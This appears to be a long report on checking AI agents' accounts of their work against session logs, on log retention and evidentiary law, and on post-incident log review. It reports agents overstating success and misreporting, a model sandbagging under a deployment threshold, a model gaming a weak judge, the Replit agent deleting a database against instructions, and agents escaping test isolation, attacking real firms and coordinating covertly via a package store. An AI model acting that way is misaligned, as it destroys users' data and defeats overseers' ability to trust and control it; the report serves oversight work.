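In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published an early study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run Python programs and defended such claims when challenged. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. These claims were easy to check because the model could not have run any code. Agents with tools mix true and false claims, so the checker has to go through the log.

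Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, against the record. One author compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or contradicted it. The sessions came from early adopters working on public code, and the researchers present the figure as a description of their sample, so it may not hold for a company's private projects.

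The same team classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for example by announcing that a whole task was done when one screen still had the old controls. Misreported observations, such as a wrong count, made up 13.3%. Resolving each problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The collection excludes false claims that no user noticed, which may be of other kinds.

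*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and modify other agents, uses a stricter standard: it counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Six reports on newly built agents failed. In four of them, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Another builder, the model Qwen3.6, said its web-research agent was complete and every citation resolved, one round after an evaluator had told it that no citations matched. In a separate task, the modified agents reported on their own work, and 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a report contained at least one contradiction. These figures aren't comparable with Yang's 37%, because both the standard and the unit of counting differ.

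Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the steps agents planned, the steps they took and the steps their reports implied. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps. A reviewer with little time could start by checking whether the report presents any of those abandoned steps as done.

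### Mistake, guess, omission or lie

A model's account may be false or incomplete because the model misread a result or filled a gap with a plausible guess. The model may also have left out an event to keep the report short, or because the event reflected badly on its work. The account is deliberately false only if the model had the true information, used it, and produced a contrary statement to mislead.

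The Replit case of July 2025 shows how little a comparison between the machine's account and the record can settle. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding service Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later confirmed the deletion in a reply to Lemkin's posts. The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. According to a Lemkin post reproduced by LatestLY, it claimed to have destroyed all versions, but the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data that still existed.

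Lemkin recovered the data, which contradicts the agent's claim about the rollback but doesn't explain why the agent made it. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. A log would help to distinguish these explanations. Ignorance would be a poor explanation if the log showed that the agent had opened a page describing the rollback function an hour earlier. If nothing in the agent's input mentioned the function, a guess would be more likely.

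The agent's later explanation is no better as evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". A checker can compare the claim about commands with the database log and the list of approvals, but no event in either could support the claim of panic. A model just accused of destroying data may produce an account of panic because people write such accounts in that situation.

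*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty in language models separately from accuracy, by comparing what a model states under pressure to mislead with what it states without that pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A reviewer can make a similar comparison by asking the agent a neutral question about the disputed event. If the agent in the invented example correctly answers that the test command failed to start, it was probably able to read the error. But that doesn't show that the information had any influence when the model wrote "all tests pass".

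Agents can also contradict their own correct records. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines emails that agents in the AI Village sent to charities and other organisations. Some agents made false claims although their memory files contained the correct fact, and the reviewers found no stated intention to deceive. In one case, a charity explicitly declined an agent's proposal, but the agent's reasoning treated the polite reply as a sign of engagement. That looks more like wishful interpretation than a plan to lie, although stated reasoning is weak evidence of either.

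The checker's notes should stay close to what the log can establish. Another reader can verify a note such as "False; the contrary result was in the model's input at call 4", but "The agent lied" goes further than the comparison can support.

### Training models to admit faults

Developers have tried training models to give more honest accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating in the answer doesn't reduce the model's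 reward.

OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as a case in which the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. The 4.4% therefore seems to be a share of all test cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had broken an instruction in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

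Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect confessions to work even with a fallible judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward. But in the confession, the model can point to the trick it used, which is easy to verify. As long as an honest confession convinces the judge more often than a false one, confessing honestly earns more reward.

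An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. A model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge accepted many of them. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

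The follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Afterwards, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to call the misbehaviour a failure instead of expressing uncertainty. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which told the model that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Some models respond to this by failing on purpose. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold, so a log built on such confessions would record the action correctly but omit the motive.

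OpenAI found that nearly all the cases confessions missed were ones where the model was confused or hadn't registered its mistake, and this is the most important limit for session logs. If the invented agent had misread "failed to start" as "no failures", it would have had nothing to confess. A confession also follows a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer every question honestly while problems nobody thought to ask about stay hidden.

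Anthropic tested other methods on models it had set up to state things they would otherwise treat as false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%, so about a third of the answers were still not honest. Neither company's experiments measured the accuracy of work logs over many sessions. A harness could reasonably request a confession at the end of each session, as long as somebody checks it like the rest of the account.

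### Using a second model as the checker

Comparing 240 claims with a long log is tedious, so most organisations will want a model to do it. Two studies tested a model against human readers on SWE-chat sessions and got very different results.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't place. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model and the human reader agreed on 56%. If each had given the same proportions of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 45%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the human rejected and rejected seven that the human accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

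Yang and colleagues built their checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. FaithDetector receives the report and the preceding record, with guidance based on the kinds of false claim the team had found earlier, and must give an excerpt, evidence and a reason for each verdict. The team compared its verdicts with human judgments on 2,356 claims. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This simpler version missed one claim that FaithDetector flagged, in which the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" although it loaded more entries when the user pressed a button.

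The two studies used different models, instructions and selections of claims, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the better result. Yang's test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, and the researchers acknowledge that their annotations and their detector may share errors. A team that wants to rely on a model checker should first have people mark a few hundred claims from its own sessions and compare their marks with the checker's.

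If FaithDetector's rates held for the 12 invented sessions, it would raise about 17 alarms, of which about 16 would be right. It would miss about two of the 18 claims that were contradicted or had no evidence. A person could read 17 alarms in an afternoon. The two misses would be among the 223 claims that raised no alarm, so the person should also check a random sample of those and every one that concerns an irreversible action. Even this becomes difficult for very large incidents. METR (2026), which investigates risks from AI systems, had to delegate much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

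Ordinary software can do the simplest checks, such as comparing a reported row count with the count in the database, so that fewer verdicts depend on a model's reading of the record.

Yang and colleagues caution that an agent trained on an imperfect checker's verdicts may learn to evade the checker. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model that simulated software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. These assurances raised its scores from a model judge without making the output more accurate. Developers who train on the verdicts should keep a set of human-marked claims out of the training, so that they can compare a rising score from the checker with people's judgments.

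## Keeping logs lawfully and using them in court

A checker can compare an agent's account with the record only if the record still exists and the checker is allowed to read it. The law affects both conditions. It can require a company to keep a log, delete part of one, or stop a deletion it has promised its users.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk. The agent in the invented session, which tidies a customer table, probably would not, but it would if it ranked job applicants.

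*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, on record-keeping, requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name, which need not be the company that runs the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

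The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not include searches that found no match. This spares passers-by from having their faces stored, but an investigator couldn't use the minimum record to work out how often the system failed to recognise someone it should have.

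Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, tells companies to keep logs for the longer of the two periods when another law also sets one. Neither article says that, and their wording allows data protection law to shorten the six months as well as extend them.

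These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agent whose developer replaces the model every few months might lose the exemption quickly, depending on how regulators interpret "significant".

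### The draft standards

As the appliedAI Institute points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, reasoning, file formats or protection against alteration. A provider has to work out what to record from its own risk assessment, by listing the situations that could cause harm and asking its developers whether existing logs would reveal them.

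The words "under its control" also leave a gap, because a company that uses a hosted agent and never receives the logs has none to keep. The contract should therefore settle who keeps them. The privacy association IAPP lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the gaps in deployers' preparations. Retrieving a complete session from five months ago, while someone watches, is much better proof than a written policy of keeping logs for six months.

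Two draft standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard 24970, makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. It sorts the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Timestamps should be as precise as the purpose requires, and the order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible. The provider must also document why it chose those events, its retention policy and what the system does if the log runs out of space. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that errors need a code, a severity and a record of retries and recovery. Under the draft, a company should store long term only the logs it needs for legal or regulatory purposes.

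The European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, connects this material to the Act. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, which would cover an approval that nobody gave. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log can meet that definition without showing what caused an error.

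The European draft is also stricter on retention. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose a hiring system rejects older applicants more often, but this shows up only in the employer's annual figures. Deleting the logs after six months would meet the Act's minimum, but they would be gone before anyone noticed the pattern.

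Neither standard was final in June, when Smith (2026) described their progress in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. Catalogue entries for the European editions give publication dates in May and June 2027. If that schedule holds, providers will have about six months between publication and the first deadline.

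### State law in the United States

The best-known AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent of Article 12. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also concerns safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires a company to record what an agent did in an ordinary session. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but this notice requirement does not oblige them to log what the system does.

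Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including inputs and outputs, for four years, which is eight times the EU's minimum. But the regulations cover data about decisions, so an employer could comply without keeping a step-by-step log of how an agent reached them.

### Logs that expire before anyone asks

When no legal duty applies, the default settings of the model provider and the harness usually determine how long a log lasts. OpenAI's 2025 API terms allowed it to keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and Google's terms for Gemini allowed 55 days. Anthropic committed to deleting most commercial customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but could keep flagged content for up to two years. For personal accounts, it introduced a five-year retention period for users who let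 it train on their chats. Providers change these terms often, so a company should check the version in its own contract.

Approved business customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after answering, apart from exceptions in the contract. This reduces the damage from a break-in at the provider. It also makes the customer's copy the only full one, so if the harness didn't save the exact text the model processed, nobody can obtain it later.

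The invented session took place on 5 October 2026. If the provider keeps text for 30 days, its copy is deleted on 4 November. A harness log with a six-month limit lasts until 5 April 2027. A customer who logs in once a year and finds the account missing in June 2027 will be too late to get either copy. The retention period should depend on how long a mistake can go unnoticed, so logs of irreversible actions, such as deletions, should be kept longer than logs of searches.

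Storage is rarely a good reason for a short period. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, with an average of 100,000 tokens of text per session. At four bytes per token, the text takes 400 kilobytes, and 100 events with a kilobyte of metadata each add another 100. Six months of logs then need

10,000 × 183 × 0.5 MB ≈ 915 GB

Storing this costs about $18 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. If the harness instead saves the whole input at each of 50 model calls, each adding 2,000 tokens, the total is about 19 terabytes, or $380 a month. A hundred screenshots per session, at 500 kilobytes each, would take 92 terabytes and cost about $1,800 a month. Searching and protecting the logs will probably cost more than storing them.

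How long a log must be kept can also change after the session. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to make up for the loss. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A log store therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for chosen sessions, and should record who suspended it and when.

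### Privacy and erasure

A complete log is also a large collection of personal information. If the invented agent had printed the duplicate rows instead of counting them, the harness would have copied customers' email addresses from a protected database into a file that engineers can search. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Keeping logs for a possible investigation is a real purpose, but it doesn't justify letting every engineer read every prompt.

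Access limits are the least damaging safeguard because they leave the evidence intact. Engineers can use the metadata for routine work, and a smaller group can open the full text for a stated reason. The system should log each time they do.

Redaction takes more care, because if the harness replaced every email address with "removed", a reviewer could no longer tell that the agent had grouped customers by address. A keyed hash avoids this by using a secret key to compute a code from each address, so that identical addresses always produce identical codes. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and compare the results. The codes reduce the risk, but they still count as personal data for whoever holds the key, so the company still has duties over them.

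Erasure seems to conflict with a hash chain, in which removing one entry breaks every later link. The usual solution is to encrypt each entry with its own random key and build the chain from the encrypted text:

```
c(i) = Encrypt( k(i), entry(i) )
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || c(i) )
```

If the company must erase entry i, it destroys the key k(i). The encrypted text c(i) stays in place and the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the entry. The company then adds a new entry with the date and reason for the erasure, because a later reader may otherwise suspect a cover-up.

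Destroying a key erases the text it protects only if no copy of the key survives. In Agent Flight Recorder, for example, the key for an epoch opens everything in it, so an event stays readable after its own key is destroyed if the epoch's key still exists. Backups of the key store cause the same problem. The text may also survive in the agent's notes, in a compaction summary or on the provider's servers. An entry that concerns two people is harder to handle because erasing it for one removes the other's record too, though encrypting each field with its own key helps.

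The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. If a customer is already suing over a deleted account, the company can usually keep the record of the deletion.

### The ChatGPT conversations

The copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI shows that a court can quickly override a deletion policy. The newspaper sued in December 2023. It and other publishers later sought ChatGPT's outputs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. At the time, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

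On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and most API use, so OpenAI had to keep conversations that people with no part in the case had asked it to delete. Business customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty for new conversations as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

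The parties next disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to produce. The publishers had wanted 120 million but accepted a sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

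OpenAI's privacy objection was serious, because someone who described their divorce, employer and home town may still be recognisable after software removes names and phone numbers. The judges relied on three safeguards together: a sample that was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the data. They also had a good reason to reject the keyword search, because conversations that don't reproduce an article can still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence and are needed to estimate how common copying is.

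A company that keeps agent logs should expect similar demands. Its privacy notice should mention that a court may stop the company from deleting logs. If the logs can be separated by customer, country and date, the company can propose an order that covers only some of them.

### Getting a log admitted

A party who offers a log in an American federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, one way to authenticate the output of a process is to explain the process and show that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability, and a warning from the rules committee's reporter, its legal adviser, that abolishing the rule could have unintended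 consequences for simple machine records.

Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been able to replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, if a qualified person certifies that they were verified through a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes. For the invented session, an engineer could certify how the harness records events, and a technician could certify that the file in court matches the file on the server. The party offering the records must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the records and the certificates.

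The second certificate shows only that the copy matches the log as it stood when the technician computed the hash. If the technician did so after the lawsuit began, the certificate cannot rule out edits in the preceding months. Comparing the log with an earlier hash held outside the company would reveal any edits made after that hash was computed.

An authenticated log can still be excluded as hearsay, because courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time and keeping such records was a regular practice. The opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the record is untrustworthy. A company that logs every session is in a much better position to use the exception than one that starts logging after a complaint.

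The hearsay rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth map showing a marker and its coordinates. The court held that if the program had generated the marker automatically, no person had made the assertion and the rule didn't apply. It said that concerns about malfunction or tampering are questions of authentication. On that reasoning, a harness's own entries are not hearsay, but the log also contains the words of users, managers and a model.

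| Entry in the log | What it is | What the party offering it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "1204 rows deleted", with a time | Output of ordinary software | The recorder produces accurate results |
| A manager's note that the customer had agreed | A person's assertion | A hearsay exception applies |
| "All tests pass", as proof of what the agent told the user | Words whose truth doesn't matter | The agent sent them |
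| "All tests pass", as proof that the tests passed | A model's assertion | The model's reports are reliable |

### The machine as its own witness

The agent's reports, in the last row of the table, are the hardest to certify as accurate. A qualified person can certify that a harness copies the database's reply correctly, but more than a third of the agent reports in the sample that Yang and colleagues checked contained an unfaithful claim. A party who wants to prove that the tests passed should offer the test program's output instead of the agent's report.

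An explanation that someone demands after an incident may also fail to qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement that its train driver had given two days after an accident. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a record made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation. The Replit agent produced its account of having "panicked" in similar circumstances, and nobody could question the model under oath about what it meant.

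A customer could also offer an AI agent's account as evidence against the company that operated it, such as an admission that it "ran database commands without permission." The federal rules admit statements by a party's employees and agents against that party, but the drafters had people in mind. If a machine's output isn't hearsay, the customer doesn't need that provision, and the question is whether the output is reliable. The *Moffatt* ruling doesn't settle that question, because holding a company responsible for a false statement is different from treating a statement as proof.

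### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the court to examine the facts and methods behind a human expert's opinion. A party might avoid that examination by offering an AI system's conclusion directly, or through a witness who only pressed a button. To prevent this, the original draft of Rule 707, which the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, would have applied the same tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

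The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" is too broad. WLF (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. It would also cover a harness log.

In its report of 17 May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, recommended no action on Rule 707 for now. It had redrafted the rule to cover only products of "artificial intelligence", defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A party offering such evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters saw no present problem, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that parties were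 already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

According to Proskauer, the committee's parent body also declined to act in June and sent the rule back for further study. LexVisio (2026) reports that a small conference with technical experts and practitioners is scheduled for 15 October 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

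Even then, the redraft might not cover much of what an agent writes about itself. It applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. "These rows are duplicates" might qualify, since a data analyst could give that opinion. "I ran the tests" is a plain statement of fact, which a human witness could make without any expertise. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit AI output, because that rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. An agent's false claim that it ran the tests could therefore fall outside both rules, and the judge would have only the authentication requirement and the general power to exclude misleading evidence.

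### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts trusted a computer's records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office's branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that involved Horizon data. One, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 after her conviction for stealing about £74,000.

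English law had made this easier. Until 2000 a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that sub-postmasters could have used to rebut this presumption, and prosecutors often failed to disclose it.

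In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. Hash chains would only have preserved the false shortfalls exactly as Horizon recorded them.

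The defendants needed a history of Horizon's known faults and a record of who had changed the accounts from outside. An organisation that relies on agent logs should likewise keep a record of its recorder's missing entries, clock errors and software changes, and of every account that can write to the log. It should also be ready to give that information to anyone it accuses. Without it, an employee who shares a database account with an agent and is blamed for deleting customer records could, like the sub-postmasters, lack the evidence needed for a defence.

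In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, and it closed the consultation that April. Parliament had not replaced the presumption by the end of 2025. The ministry suggested that any reform exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs, and concentrate on evidence that software generates. An agent's session log would contain both kinds, sometimes in one entry, as when the harness captures a sentence that the model generated.

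## Reviewing logs after an incident

A company can keep its session logs sealed and lawful for months without anyone reading them. When somebody reports damage, a reviewer has to find a few relevant events in more text than a whole team could read. The order of work matters because a clean-up job could permanently delete entries during the first week of the review, whereas the reviewer can repeat a search later.

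### The order of work

In the invented example, the nightly clean-up keeps deleting customers who share an email address, and a user reports a missing account on 9 October. The review has seven steps.

1. Preserve the records. The reviewer suspends automatic deletion, copies the harness and database logs to storage the agent's accounts can't reach, and takes a snapshot of the customer table before anyone restores rows. Somebody stops the nightly job at the same time.
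2. Fix the scope in writing. It should cover everything the agent could have done, which is usually more than the reported damage. Here that means every session that used the agent's database account, including those before 5 October.
3. Gather records from systems that don't depend on one another, such as the harness, the database, the backups and the email server.
4. Search them, and write down the search terms.
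5. Estimate what the search missed, by reading a random sample of the sessions it passed over or by one of the other methods below.
6. Build a timeline that gives the source of each entry and the likely error in its time.
7. State the limits, including records nobody could obtain and questions nobody examined.

Reviewers seldom get through these steps in one pass. In two large reviews in 2026, one by Anthropic and one at OpenAI, the reviewers had to go back to the second or third step after later work showed that they had started with too few records.

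### Anthropic's review of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had found three incidents by the second day of the review. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text as an exercise. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

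In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth run, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

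The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular, which built the exercises, knew about the open connection. Neither had carefully validated the internet access paths or monitored the logs in real time, and both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. People probably opened these logs mainly to see whether the model had found the secret text, so they had little reason to check whose server it was attacking.

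Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the activity either. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but PyPI had no reason to connect it with a test at Anthropic.

### What a screen flags

Nobody can read 141,006 runs closely, so a review starts with a screen, a quick automatic check that flags some runs for a person to read. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a screen flags all six affected runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

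141,000 × 0.01 = 1,410 false alarms

6 / 1,416 ≈ 0.4% of flagged runs are real

The reader would go through about 235 harmless runs for each affected one. At 20 minutes per flagged run, this would take 472 hours, or about three weeks for four people. This estimate assumes the screen also identifies which passage to read, because each affected run contained 10 to 34 hours of active work and nobody could read one in full in 20 minutes.

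A second screen with the same error rate would cut the 1,410 false alarms to about 14 if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. Two passes by the same model over the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A second screen that uses a different record would be better. For example, the first could search transcripts for public internet addresses, and the second could check the flagged runs against the network gateway's log.

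Each screen also misses some real cases. If each catches 90%, the two together catch 81%, or about five of the six runs. They would mostly miss incidents that left a single transcript. A 90% screen would miss each of the two single-run incidents one time in ten. It would almost never miss all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, and finding one of them would have been enough to lead a reviewer to the others.

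### The fourth incident

The first review, in July, missed an incident. In September Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026, during an exercise from the same partner. To save time, the July review had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

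The mistake was therefore in the scope of the review. The January transcript was not among the 141,006 under review, so no amount of rereading or random sampling would have revealed it. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer has to compare the list of runs under review with an independent list of everything that ran, such as the scheduler's records or the bills for computing time.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

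A scan that finds all four known incidents could still miss about half of all incidents. If it catches a share r of all incidents, it will find all four with probability r⁴, which stays above 5% as long as r is above about 47%. The designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, which made the test easier to pass.

The September account also describes more serious damage. In July, Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4.7 runs had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it retracts some of the July post's claims about the models' beliefs. Publishing early was still reasonable, because the affected organisations needed to know and the July post said it reflected Anthropic's current understanding. But readers should treat the first report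 of any incident as a minimum account of the damage.

### Estimating what a search missed

Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. By the earlier rule for clean samples, a reviewer who read 300 of 139,590 cleared runs without finding an attack could still have missed about 1,400. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of six missed runs, the reviewer would have to read n of the N cleared runs, where

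(1 − n/N)⁶ = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 55,000. No team will do that, so rare events call for other methods.

A reviewer can estimate how many attacks a screen catches by planting known cases. The reviewer takes 50 harmless transcripts, edits an attack into each, and mixes them with the real ones. If the screen flags 45 of the 50 planted cases, it probably catches between 79% and 96% of attacks like those. It may do worse on attacks that the person who wrote the planted cases didn't imagine.

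Another way to estimate how many suspicious runs were missed is to compare two separate searches. Suppose one finds 20 suspicious runs, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests that it catches about 60% of all suspicious runs. If its 15 finds are 60% of the total, the total is about 25. The two searches together found 23, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same runs, as two searches by one model probably would.

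### A thousand agents and a message board

The attack on Hugging Face produced much more evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the internal store they downloaded software packages from. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

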